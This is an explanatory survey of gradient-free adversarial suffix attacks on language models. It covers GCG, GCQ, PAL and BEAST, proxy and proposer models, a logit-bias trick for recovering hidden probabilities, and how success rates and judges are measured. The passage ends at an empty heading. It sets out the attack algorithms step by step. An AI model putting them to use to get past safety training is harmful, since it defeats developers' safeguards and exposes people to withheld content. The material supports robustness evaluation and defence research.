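# Second language models as token proposers in gradient-free attacks on language models

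## What does a gradient-free attack on a language model have to do?

A gradient-free attack on a language model (the target model) is an automated search for a short text that makes the model produce output its developers trained it to withhold. The search uses only the model's outputs, whereas the best-known automated attacks depend on derivatives computed through the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers run these searches to measure how well safety training resists attack, and an attacker can run the same code.

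Language models work on chunks of text called tokens. A common English word is usually one token, while "Bonjour" might be split into "Bon" and "jour". A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Meta's Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. To write a reply, the software picks a next token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. It can pick the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities. With random draws, the same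 prompt can produce a refusal on one try and an answer on the next.

### What the attacker controls and what the attacker sees

Safety training shifts these probabilities so that a harmful request is likely to get a refusal and unlikely to get a compliant answer. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training for GPT-5 that rewards partial, safe help where older models refused outright. Compliant answers remain possible, though, and an attack looks for input that shifts the probabilities back.

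The attacker controls only part of the model's input. A chat program places the user's words in a template, between the developer's instructions and a marker that starts the model's reply. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) left the user's request unchanged and appended 20 tokens. These extra tokens, called the adversarial suffix, don't have to make sense to a human reader.

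How an attacker can search for a suffix depends on their access to the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's access and knowledge, and slides by Vassilev name three levels of knowledge: white-box, gray-box and black-box. For language models, white-box access means having the weights, gray-box access means seeing output probabilities but not the weights, and black-box access means seeing only the text of the reply. Some papers use these terms differently. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) uses "black-box" for any attack without direct access to the weights, though its own attack needs output probabilities.

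A provider can also withdraw grey-box access. Hayase and colleagues report that OpenAI stopped returning probabilities for prompt tokens around September 2023, and in March 2024 closed the workaround the researchers had been using. The remaining way to infer the same probabilities was slower and more expensive.

### The target-prefix loss

A search needs a number to push down, and "misbehaviour" is not a number. Zou and colleagues settled on the opening of the reply. The attacker chooses a few words with which a compliant reply could begin, then measures how improbable the target model makes them:

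$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{*}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(x^{*}_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n},\, x^{*}_{n+1:n+i-1})$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ is the whole input of $n$ tokens, including the template, request and suffix. The $H$ starred tokens are the chosen opening, and $p$ is the probability that the target model assigns to each one given all the tokens before it. With the minus sign, the loss is zero when the opening is certain and grows as the opening becomes less probable.

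In a harmless example, the user asks for the capital of Peru and the attacker wants the reply to begin with "Bonjour", which is two tokens, so $H$ is 2. With the starting suffix, the model gives "Bon" a probability of 0.02 and then "jour" a probability of 0.9. The product is 0.018 and the loss is 4.02. Swapping one token of the suffix raises the two probabilities to 0.30 and 0.95, and their product to 0.285. The loss falls to 1.26, so the search keeps the swap.

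The attack targets only the opening of the reply because prescribing a complete answer would single out one wording among many acceptable ones. Targeting the first token alone would specify too little, as Zou and colleagues explain, since a suffix could make "Sure" likely by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke. Their openings therefore agree to the request and repeat it. The attacker hopes that a reply which starts by complying will continue to comply.

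A model that begins with the target opening often still fails to answer the request. *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) collected 800 replies from Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 under a gradient-based attack with this loss, and labelled them by hand. As the loss fell, flat refusals became rarer, but incomplete or off-topic replies took their place, and the failure rate stayed above 80%. The researchers then wrote the opening into the reply themselves, which drives the loss to zero without any search, but success rates hardly improved. In the harmless example, the reply "Bonjour! The capital of Peru is Lima" would have a perfect loss but wouldn't give the answer in French. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) reports that some models repeat the affirmative opening and then refuse.

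The average loss per token can also be low while the first token is still very improbable, a problem that *Don't Say No* (2024) calls token shift. Suppose an eight-token opening has a probability of 0.01 for its first token and 0.99 for each of the other seven. Its average loss is 0.58, the same as that of a second opening with a probability of about 0.56 at every token. Greedy decoding never produces the first opening but always produces the second, because each of the second opening's tokens is the most probable choice.

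Low loss is still useful. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024) reports that on Vicuna-13B, an open chat model from 2023, high-loss attacks generally failed, while low-loss attacks included both successes and failures. The loss is therefore good enough for discarding bad candidates, which is most of what a search has to do, but it cannot show that a remaining candidate will succeed.

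### Counting successes

The main result reported for an attack is usually its attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests for which it works. This rate depends heavily on how many attempts each request gets. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes an ASR that averages over attempts from one that counts a request as a success if any attempt succeeds. The second, written ASR@k, rises with the number of attempts $k$ even when the attack gets no better. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$.

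Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, calculate that with $p$ at 0.01 and 392 attempts, the result is 0.98. They took the 392 from a published comparison in which a new method scored 0.89 with that many sampled replies per request, while an older one scored 0.31 with a single reply. They also sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a very random setting, and reached 0.83 without any attack, though many of those requests were fairly innocuous. An ASR is therefore hard to interpret without its k. Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, draw five replies to each prompt and accept a success in any of them, so their figures are ASR@5.

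An attack also needs a judge, which is the rule or model that decides whether a given reply is a success. The oldest kind looks for refusal phrases and counts every reply without one as a success. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) lists 29 such phrases, including "I'm sorry", "illegal" and even "Hello!". Gibberish therefore counts as a success, while a fully compliant reply that contains the word "illegal" counts as a refusal. The method is still used because it takes almost no compute. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) applies a 30-phrase list to about 215,000 replies, with a language-model judge as a check. Such lists will increasingly miss refusals from models that redirect politely instead of apologising.

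A trained classifier classifies a reply by its content. The one from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 13B that takes a description of the forbidden behaviour and the reply, and outputs yes or no. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) found that it agreed with human labels on 88.3% of 400 request–reply pairs. Judges that break the decision into parts did slightly better, agreeing on up to 92.3%.

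An attack's measured success rate can differ by about 30 percentage points depending on the judge. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, scored one attack both by checking for refusal phrases and by asking GPT-4o. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the success rate was 93.3% by refusal phrases and 62.6% by GPT-4o. On Llama-3.2-1B, it was 68.7% and 39.9%.

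Model-based judges also make mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with 6,642 human labels, found that four of them, including HarmBench's, did barely better than chance on average. This result and Mu's figures can both be right, because the audit's human labellers saw only replies that another automated judge had already marked harmful, which left out the easy refusals, while Mu's 400 pairs included refusals. A judge can be good at recognising refusals but still poor at telling a real answer from one with no substance.

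Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic of the damage. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the expected measured rate for single attempts is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge accepts and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. An attack that truly works 10% of the time, under a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, comes out at 27%. Weak attacks gain most from a lenient judge, because they supply the most failures for it to misread.

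### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a given language model. For a text of $N$ tokens it is the exponential of the average negative log-probability:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\right)$$

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of "The cat sat down" probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.25. The negative logarithms are 1.61, 2.30, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average is 1.50, so the perplexity is $e^{1.50}$, or about 4.5. The model was roughly as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among four or five equally likely tokens. Replacing "down" with a token of probability 0.0001 raises the perplexity to 31.6. Because one strange token in four can raise perplexity this much, some defences use it to filter prompts.

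Papers on these attacks use two different perplexities. The perplexity of the suffix under a model measures how natural the attack text is. Sadasivan and colleagues also use the perplexity of the chosen opening, given the prompt, as their attack loss. For an opening of fixed length, this loss ranks candidates in the same order as the target-prefix loss. The attacker wants the opening's perplexity to be low whether or not the suffix reads well, and in the Bonjour example it falls from 7.5 to 1.9.

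### One step of Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou and colleagues introduced the Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) attack in 2023, and researchers still compare later methods against it. GCG improves a suffix by changing one token at a time. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000, each step has 640,000 possible choices, which is far too many to run the model on all of them.

GCG therefore starts by roughly estimating how the loss would change if each vocabulary token were placed at each position in the suffix. It represents each suffix token as a vector with a 1 at the token's index in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to these vectors. One backward pass gives linear estimates for every possible swap. At each position, GCG keeps the 256 tokens with the lowest estimated loss. It then draws 512 swaps at random from the resulting 5,120.

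GCG then puts each of the 512 swaps into the prompt, runs the model forward and computes the actual loss. It needs this check because the linear estimate from the gradient can be badly wrong for a change as large as a token swap. In the Bonjour example, where the loss is 4.02, a swap predicted to lower the loss a lot might instead raise it to 4.5. GCG keeps the swap with the lowest measured loss and repeats the process. At the standard setting of 500 steps, this takes 256,000 forward evaluations.

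The make-up of the shortlist greatly affects the result. AutoPrompt (2020) works almost identically to GCG but picks one position in advance and considers swaps only there. Zou and colleagues tested both methods on forcing exact strings out of two models, with the same number of forward evaluations for each method. GCG succeeded on 88% of strings against AutoPrompt's 25% on Vicuna-7B, and on 57% against 3% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Both models are old and small. When Tan and colleagues ran GCG on GPT-OSS-20B in 2025, GPT-4o judged only 4.0% of attempts on a standard set of harmful requests successful, although their runs used less than a tenth as many forward evaluations as Zou and colleagues had used.

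### Proposing and scoring

GCG uses the gradient only to make its shortlist. Choosing among the 512 candidates requires only the loss, which an attacker who can see the relevant output probabilities can compute without the weights. Hayase and colleagues used this observation to build attacks that query a remote model directly, and they describe the gradient as "a rather weak signal" even where it is available. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) shows that white-box attackers can skip the backward pass too, by using a simple linear formula to predict the gradient from the model's internal state. GCG still checks candidate losses as before. This method is not gradient-free, since it reads those internal states and learns the formula from real gradients, but it shows that GCG can change how it makes the shortlist without changing how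 it checks the candidates.

A gradient-free attack has to propose candidates and score them without using gradients. The candidates can be chosen at random, or they can come from the target model's own next-token predictions or from a second language model. A language model that supplies candidates through its next-token probabilities is a proposer, and whatever ranks the candidates is a scorer.

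Proposing and scoring candidates require different levels of access to the target model. Scoring by the target-prefix loss requires at least grey-box access. An attacker who sees only the target's text output must rank candidates another way, such as by a judge's scores or by the loss on a proxy model, an open model that stands in for the target. Proposing tokens from the target's own predictions also requires access to its probabilities. Proposing them at random or from a second model on the attacker's own machine requires no access to the target.

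## Why bring in a second language model?

One reason is that a second model can shrink the search. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows $32{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{90}$, different 20-token suffixes. If a language model proposes only 48 tokens for each position, given the text so far, $48^{20}$ remain, or about $10^{34}$. *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024), which trains a language model to write suffixes, uses the figure of 48. That still leaves too many suffixes to try, so such attacks choose one token at a time. Scoring 48 tokens at each of 20 positions takes 960 loss evaluations, whereas scoring the whole vocabulary at each would take 640,000.

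The same arithmetic applies to 48 random tokens, so it doesn't by itself justify using a language model. A proposer helps only if working suffixes are more common among its proposals than in the whole vocabulary, and the proposer may leave out the best suffixes. In *PAL*, Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024) argue that when a language model writes the attack prompts, its output distribution limits the search, while a real attacker can use any token.

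A formula from Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *LIAR*, makes the trade-off exact. They describe the ideal source of suffixes as

$$\rho^*(q \mid x) = \frac{\rho_0(q \mid x)}{Z(x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,q)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\rho_0$ is the probability that the unmodified proposer gives to suffix $q$ after request $x$, $R$ is the target-prefix loss with its sign reversed, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The constant $\beta$ sets how closely the result must follow the proposer. In the Bonjour example, one swap lowered the loss from 4.02 to 1.26. With $\beta$ at 1, that multiplies the suffix's weight by about 16, so the new suffix comes out ahead unless the proposer finds it more than 16 times less likely than the old one. A suffix to which the proposer gives almost no probability stays out of reach however well it would work. The attack itself approximates the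 formula crudely: it samples many whole suffixes from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and keeps the one that works best on the target.

### Fluency, access and tokenizers

Language models give high probability to ordinary wording, so their proposals read more naturally than random tokens. Hayase and colleagues, whose attack starts from random token changes, concede that a perplexity filter would catch their suffixes.

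However, fluency can weaken an attack. *PromptAttack* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2022) added five tokens to film reviews to make a sentiment classifier fail. With a harmless template, the classifier was right 89.8% of the time. When a gradient shortlist and beam search chose all five tokens, accuracy fell to 33.0%, but the added text had a perplexity of 1,506. When the gradient shortlist supplied only the first token and GPT-2 wrote the rest, perplexity was only 77, but accuracy fell only to 49.1%, about what guessing would give. An attacker can also make the text more fluent without a proposer, by adding a fluency penalty to the loss and taking candidates from any source.

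A stronger reason, at least for closed targets, is that an attacker normally can't get candidate tokens from the target itself. A chat service predicts its own reply and doesn't normally reveal which tokens it would expect next in the user's message. Even for the reply, the probabilities may be limited or missing. When Sitawarin and colleagues compared commercial services in early 2024, OpenAI's chat service returned probabilities for the five most likely tokens at each step, and Anthropic's returned none. With a second model on their own machine, an attacker can continue the user's text and see the probability of every possible next token.

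Different tokenizers are a problem for gradient-based attacks when one text has to satisfy several models. *Adversarial Decoding* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2024) generates documents that a search system should retrieve, in order to sway a chat model's answer. Each model's gradient has one entry per token in its own vocabulary. The vocabularies differ, and converting tokens to text and back has no derivative, so the attacker can't add the two gradients. The method instead uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to propose tokens, and each model scores the resulting text with its own tokenizer. The tokenizer mismatch is a good reason to avoid a joint gradient, but random proposals would solve the problem equally well.

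Passing text between models can also change how it is split into tokens. For example, a search may produce the tokens "abc" and "def", but the target's tokenizer always splits "abcdef" into "abcd" and "ef". Hayase and colleagues therefore convert every candidate to text and retokenize it before scoring it, and they saw no drop in the attack's success.

The last reason is that safety training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful subjects, may also lower the probability it gives to the continuations an attacker needs. Paulus and colleagues start from Llama 2 without chat training, and GPT-2 predates such training. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which did have safety training, has also served as a proposer. These choices don't show whether safety training makes a model a worse proposer, because the models also differ in size, age and training data. A clean test would compare one model as the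 proposer before and after safety training, with the same target and scorer.

### Four jobs for a second model

A second model can propose tokens, discard weak candidates before they reach the target, score fluency, or stand in for the target. Papers often call all of these jobs "guidance", but a model's success at one is only weak evidence that it can do the others well. Researchers who attacked text classifiers had separated several of these jobs by 2020.

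Those attacks replace a few words of a text, such as a restaurant review, so that a classifier misjudges it while a person still reads it the same way. One attack from 2018 took similar words from a table and used a language model to score every altered sentence. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) instead proposed replacements with BERT, a masked language model, which predicts words from the text on both sides. The attack first hides each word in turn to see which ones matter most to the classifier. BERT then lists likely words for every position in a single pass, and the attack tries them on the classifier, starting with the most important positions.

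On restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, this attack cut the accuracy of a BERT-based classifier from 95.6% to 5.1%, using an average of 273 queries per review. TextFooler, which picks synonyms from a fixed table, cut it to 6.6% with 743 queries, and the 2018 attack cut it only to 31.0% with 6,137 queries. The three attacks differ in more than their source of words, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the proposer.

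Proposals that fit the grammar can still be useless because they change the sentence's meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) note in *BAE* that BERT may replace "good" with "bad" in "the food was good", so they added a sentence encoder, a model that measures similarity of meaning, to discard such candidates. On one dataset, annotators rated the naturalness of the attack's replacements at 3.91 out of 5, compared with 3.17 for TextFooler's and 4.26 for the original sentences.

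Their results also suggest that the proposer might work better if it is unrelated to the target. BAE's word replacements did more damage than TextFooler's in 13 of 14 comparisons against two classifiers that weren't built on BERT, but less on six of seven datasets against a classifier that was. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that words BERT rates as likely have little effect on a classifier built from BERT. If so, using the target itself as the proposer would weaken the attack. But Li and colleagues also used BERT to attack BERT classifiers and still beat TextFooler on all four of their document classification datasets, so relatedness can't be the whole explanation.

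By 2023, *BeamAttack*, by Zhu, Zhao and Wu, had most of the parts of a later language-model attack. BERT and a table of word similarities propose substitutes, filters discard those with the wrong part of speech or meaning, and beam search keeps the ten best partly altered texts. The search uses only the classifier's output probabilities. On film reviews, it succeeded against a BERT classifier 97.9% of the time, compared with 90.6% for BAE, but used about six times as many queries. Classifier attacks differ from suffix attacks on chat models mainly in that they edit an existing text and must preserve its meaning, whereas a suffix is new text.

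### Replacing GCG's gradient filter

Hayase and colleagues call their 2024 attack Greedy Coordinate Query (GCQ). It keeps GCG's final comparison of candidates but replaces the gradient that makes the shortlist. The target has to produce one exact harmful string under greedy decoding, so no judge is needed. The search keeps a buffer of the 128 best suffixes so far and repeats these steps:

1. Take the suffix with the lowest loss from the buffer.
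2. Make 8,192 copies, each with one random token at one random position.
3. Compute the loss of every copy on a proxy model and keep the best 32.
4. Query the target for its loss on those 32.
5. Put a copy into the buffer if it beats the worst suffix there.

The proxy, Mistral 7B, only filters random candidates and supplies no tokens itself. It discards 255 of every 256, so the attacker doesn't pay to score them on the target. The attack also computes the target's loss one token at a time and can stop once a candidate is already worse than everything in the buffer, which cut the cost by about 30%.

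The target was GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a text-completion model from 2023. The attack produced 79.6% of 574 strings with a budget of 10 cents per string, and 86.0% with 20 cents. Much of this success came from the starting prompt, which repeated the desired string, and 28% of the strings needed no search. When the attack started from random tokens instead, it produced only 2 of the first 20 strings. The GPT-3.5 results therefore don't show how much the proxy contributed.

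In tests on open models, a proxy closely related to the target was useful only when the attack also queried the target, and even then it worked much less well than using the target as its own proxy. When Vicuna 13B stood in for Vicuna 7B, suffixes optimised on the proxy alone never produced the exact string on the target. Querying the target during the search raised the success rate to 38.8%, compared with 79.1% when the target served as its own proxy.

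### Guiding the search with a proxy's gradient

PAL, short for Proxy-Guided Attack on LLMs, gives the second model more to do. Sitawarin and colleagues used Vicuna-7B as the proxy and ran the attack as follows:

1. Attack the proxy with an improved version of GCG and take the resulting suffix as the starting point.
2. Compute the proxy's gradient, list the 256 most promising tokens at each position, and draw 128 one-token swaps from the lists.
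3. Keep the 32 swaps with the lowest loss on the proxy.
4. Query the target for its loss and its reply on those 32.
5. Continue from the swap with the lowest target loss.
6. Optionally, fine-tune the proxy on the target's replies, so that it resembles the target more closely.

Step 4 was the difficult one, because OpenAI's service showed only the five likeliest tokens and the attacker's chosen opening was usually not among them. The service did let users add a constant $b$, the logit bias, to the logit of a chosen token. Adding it multiplies the ratio between that token's probability and any other's by $e^b$. The attack queries once without the bias and once with it, then recovers the hidden probability:

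$$\log p_y = \log p'_y - \log p'_1 + \log p_1 - b$$

Here $p_y$ is the hidden probability of the wanted token, $p_1$ is the probability of the most likely token, and primes mark values from the biased query. Suppose $p_1$ is 0.6 and $b$ is 10. If the biased query gives 0.688 for the wanted token and 0.187 for the most likely token, the hidden probability is about 0.0001. This method, too, stopped working in March 2024, when OpenAI stopped letting the bias affect the returned probabilities.

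At two queries per token, one step with 32 candidates and an 18-token opening would need 1,152 queries, so a limit of 25,000 queries would allow only 21 steps. PAL therefore drops a candidate once the target's reply departs from the opening, provided that another candidate has matched more of the opening. This can discard the candidate with the lowest loss over the full opening, but it allows the search to run for many more steps.

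The researchers tested PAL on 50 harmful requests and labelled the replies by hand. PAL succeeded on 84% of the requests against the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 74% against the November version. Its best result against Llama-2-7B was 48%, without fine-tuning. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which one language model rewrites whole prompts and another grades them, succeeded on 80%, 58% and 4%, respectively.

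The comparison somewhat favors PAL. After every step, PAL obtains a full reply to its best candidate, and one harmful reply anywhere in the run counts as a success. TAP's runs were far shorter, averaging 92 queries when they ran to the end. For two of the three targets, TAP's figures also come from labels on only the highest-graded reply. The gap on Llama-2-7B is too wide for these differences to explain easily, but the four-point gap on the older GPT-3.5 could well disappear if successes were counted the same way for both methods.

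PAL succeeded 48% of the time against Llama-2-7B, compared with 26% for a version that samples candidates at random instead of using the proxy. The proxy therefore seems to have helped, even though its loss didn't always follow the target's. In a run against Llama-2-13B without fine-tuning the proxy, the proxy's loss tended to rise or level off while the target's fell. With fine-tuning, both fell together. But fine-tuning lowered PAL's success rate on Llama-2-7B to 42%, so a proxy that tracks the target's loss more closely doesn't necessarily give a better attack.

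The table compares how these attacks divide the work.

| Attack | Source of candidates | Filter before the target | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Target's gradient, then random draws | None | Target's loss |
| GCQ (Hayase and colleagues) | Random token changes | Mistral 7B's loss | Target's loss |
| PAL (Sitawarin and colleagues) | Vicuna-7B's gradient, then random draws | Vicuna-7B's loss | Target's loss |
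| AdvPrompter's search (Paulus and colleagues) | A language model's next-token probabilities | None | Target's loss plus a fluency penalty |
| Adversarial Decoding (Zhang and colleagues) | A language model's next-token probabilities | None | Readability score plus scores for each goal |

Only the last two use a proposer. The success of GCQ and PAL is evidence for proxies, and it doesn't carry over to proposers.

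### Is PAL gradient-free?

PAL computes gradients at every step, but only through a model that the attacker owns. It is therefore gradient-free only if the term means that an attack uses no gradients from the target model.

Research on image classifiers offers a precedent. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) builds on an older method that changes an image in random directions and estimates the target's gradient from the changes in its output. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of such attacks, explains that the 2019 attack biases those directions towards the gradient of a substitute model. The 2019 paper nevertheless calls its attack the "prior-guided random gradient-free" method. In this tradition, "gradient-free" means that the attack does not differentiate through the target.

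By that standard, PAL counts as gradient-free. The standard is useful to defenders because it describes what an attacker needs from them. Withholding the weights doesn't stop the published form of PAL, but withholding probabilities and the logit bias does. However, the label doesn't describe the computing the attacker has to do. PAL needs an open proxy model similar enough to the target for its gradients to be useful, and a machine that can run backward passes through that proxy. An attack with a plain proposer needs only forward passes. A more complete description of PAL is "gradient-free on the target, with proxy gradients".

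Different vocabularies prevent an attacker from combining two models' gradients, but the attacker can still use one model's gradient to attack the other. PAL does this successfully with a proxy model and GPT-3.5, which use different tokenizers. It takes the gradient from the proxy and passes only text to GPT-3.5.

### How well do gradients guide the search?

Paulus and colleagues argue that an attack loses little by giving up gradients, even when they are available. One reason is that gradients are unreliable for changes as large as a token swap, which is why GCG checks its shortlist. They add that a search for fluent text has few sensible tokens to choose from at each position, so gradients have less to contribute.

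Their own comparison only partly supports this. They compared their search with AutoDAN, a 2023 attack that also writes fluent suffixes token by token but ranks candidates by a mixture of fluency and the target's gradient. Before training, their proposer produced worse suffixes than AutoDAN, as measured by the loss with its fluency penalty. Training closed the gap and sometimes reversed it. But AutoDAN tests about 2,048 candidates for each new token (about four passes over each position, with 512 candidates per pass), while their search tests 48 for each partial suffix it keeps. The untrained proposer may have done worse because it had no gradient or because it tested far fewer candidates.

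Two other experiments remove the gradient more cleanly. Sitawarin and colleagues ran their improved GCG on Llama-2-7B for 1,000 steps, with and without gradients. The model gave the chosen opening on 78% of requests with random candidates and 94% with gradients, though another table in the same paper lists 88% instead of 94%. The original GCG, which uses gradients, reached 56%, but the improved version's lead over it is weak evidence about gradients because the improved version also had a better-chosen opening, among other changes.

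Hayase and colleagues found something similar on Vicuna 7B. They changed GCG to try one token at each position, pick the position that helped most, and concentrate on it. This version needed about half as many loss queries as the original GCG when it used gradients, and it still beat the original by about 30% when it used random tokens. In both experiments, gradients helped moderately and the search worked without them. Neither experiment required fluent text, so neither tests the claim that gradients matter least when the suffix has to be fluent.

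A direct test would vary only the source of the shortlist, keeping the target, the opening, the fluency penalty and the number of target evaluations fixed. The target's gradient, a proxy's gradient, an untrained proposer and random draws would each supply the same number of tokens per position. If Paulus and colleagues are right, the advantage of the target's gradient over the untrained proposer should shrink as the fluency penalty grows. A test that needs less compute would skip the complete attack, measure the true loss of every token at a few hundred positions, and check whether the gradient or the proposer's probabilities put more of the best tokens in their top 48.

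## How does a proposer build an attack token by token?

BEAST (Beam Search-based Adversarial Attack) builds a suffix from left to right, adding one token at a time, as a language model does when it generates ordinary text. It uses only forward passes. GCG instead starts with a complete suffix and repeatedly replaces its tokens. Sadasivan and colleagues presented BEAST at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, and several later attacks build on it.

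Beam search keeps a fixed number of the best partial texts (the beam) and extends them together. The attacker chooses the number of partial suffixes in the beam, $k_1$, the number of next tokens to try for each, $k_2$, and the maximum suffix length, $L$. The search then runs as follows:

1. Give the target model the conversation up to the end of the user's request, and draw $k_1$ different first tokens at random according to its next-token probabilities.
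2. For each partial suffix, draw $k_2$ different next tokens in the same way, which makes $k_1 \times k_2$ candidates.
3. Add the rest of the chat template to each candidate and compute the target's loss on the chosen opening.
4. Keep the $k_1$ candidates with the lowest loss.
5. Record the best of them if it beats every earlier suffix.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the suffixes have $L$ tokens, then return the recorded one.

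The same model both proposes and scores, and what it predicts depends on where its input ends. In steps 1 and 2, the input ends inside the user's message, so the model predicts how the user would continue. In step 3, the template closes the message, so the model predicts how the assistant would begin its reply.

BEAST has to lengthen every suffix in every round, even when all the candidates are worse than the texts they came from. The record in step 5 protects against this, so the attack can return a suffix shorter than $L$.

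### One step by hand

Suppose again that the user asks for the capital of Peru and the attacker wants the reply to begin with "Bonjour". If $k_1 = 2$ and $k_2 = 3$, the beam holds two partial suffixes, "Please answer" and "My teacher", and the model proposes three next tokens for each. These numbers are invented.

| Partial suffix | Proposed token | Probability of the token | Loss on "Bonjour" | Result |
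|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please answer | briefly | 0.30 | 4.4 | Dropped |
| Please answer | in | 0.22 | 2.9 | Kept |
| Please answer | as | 0.03 | 3.8 | Dropped |
| My teacher | asked | 0.35 | 4.6 | Dropped |
| My teacher | says | 0.15 | 4.3 | Dropped |
| My teacher | speaks | 0.02 | 2.3 | Kept |

The best candidate is "My teacher speaks", although "speaks" was the least likely of the six tokens. The most likely token, "asked", gave the highest loss. The probabilities affect only which tokens are tried, and the attack then selects among the candidates by loss alone. An ordinary beam search, which keeps the most probable text, would have kept "My teacher asked" and "Please answer briefly" if the two partial suffixes had started out equally likely.

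The search also drew "speaks" by luck. If many very rare tokens share the rest of the probability after "My teacher", three draws include "speaks" only about 7% of the time. Fifteen draws would include it about 40% of the time, but most of the other draws would be rare tokens. A larger $k_2$ therefore makes a successful suffix more likely and a readable one less likely.

Step 4 can also discard a good suffix too early. "Please answer as" has a loss of 3.8, but "Please answer as a Parisian" might have had a lower loss than any suffix in the table. Once the search drops "Please answer as", it can't return to it.

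### What BEAST achieved

For models with about 7 billion parameters, Sadasivan and colleagues set $k_1$ and $k_2$ to 15 and $L$ to 40. After the first token, a full run has 39 rounds of 225 candidates, or 8,775 loss evaluations, about 3% of the 256,000 in a standard GCG run. *ADAPT* (2026), which uses a similar search to find prompts for studying a model's internal features, points out that the forward pass that scores a candidate also gives the probabilities for its next token, which further reduces computation. This works because a language model's prediction at each position depends only on the text before it, so the closing template and chosen opening that follow the suffix don't affect the prediction at its end.

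The researchers tested BEAST on the first 100 requests in AdvBench, the set of harmful requests published with GCG, and gave each attack one or two minutes per request on a single graphics card. The table shows ASR@5 in percent, measured with a refusal-phrase judge. The last column shows the best result among three rival attacks.

| Target model | No attack | BEAST, one minute | BEAST, two minutes | Best rival, one minute |
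|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 7 | 89 | 96 | 46 |
| Vicuna-13B | 1 | 82 | 93 | 44 |
| Mistral-7B | 43 | 83 | 87 | 68 |
| Guanaco-7B | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Falcon-7B | 97 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Pythia-7B | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 9 | 12 | 2 |

Guanaco, Falcon and Pythia hardly ever refused even without the attack, so their success rates don't measure how well it works. The 89% success rate on Vicuna-7B is impressive for one minute of computing, but five attempts per prompt make it easier to reach. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, 36% would be enough to reach 89% overall.

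The time limit also favours BEAST. Without it, BEAST reached 98% on Vicuna-7B in 2.65 minutes per request. An evolutionary attack that starts from human-written prompts reached only 10% in one minute, but it reached 100% in 2.87 minutes, using paid calls to GPT-4. BEAST has a much clearer advantage over the gradient-based attack AutoDAN, which took 66 minutes and reached only 70%.

Human raters mostly agreed with the refusal-phrase judge on Vicuna-7B. The researchers showed each of 50 prompt-reply pairs from the longer runs to five paid workers, who found that the model had given the requested information 96% of the time. This check covered only Vicuna-7B, so it doesn't show that the judge was right about the other models.

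Against Llama-2-7B, BEAST succeeded on only 9% of requests in one minute and 12% in two. Sadasivan and colleagues attribute this to the model's careful fine-tuning. That training could have made the chosen opening so unlikely that hardly any suffix helps, or it could have made Llama 2 a poor source of tokens for attacking itself. Since Llama 2 was both the proposer and the target, the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

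An attacker can give BEAST a different goal by changing the loss. In one experiment, the search looked for suffixes that made the model's own reply as improbable as possible, without specifying what the reply should be. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set that people often answer wrongly. According to human raters, wrong answers rose from 37% to 52% on Vicuna-7B and from 41% to 53% on Llama-2-7B. The suffixes therefore affected Llama 2's answers, even though it rarely complied with harmful requests. However, the researchers compared the attacked questions only with clean ones, so some of the increase may come from adding any strange text after the question.

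### Does BEAST use a second model?

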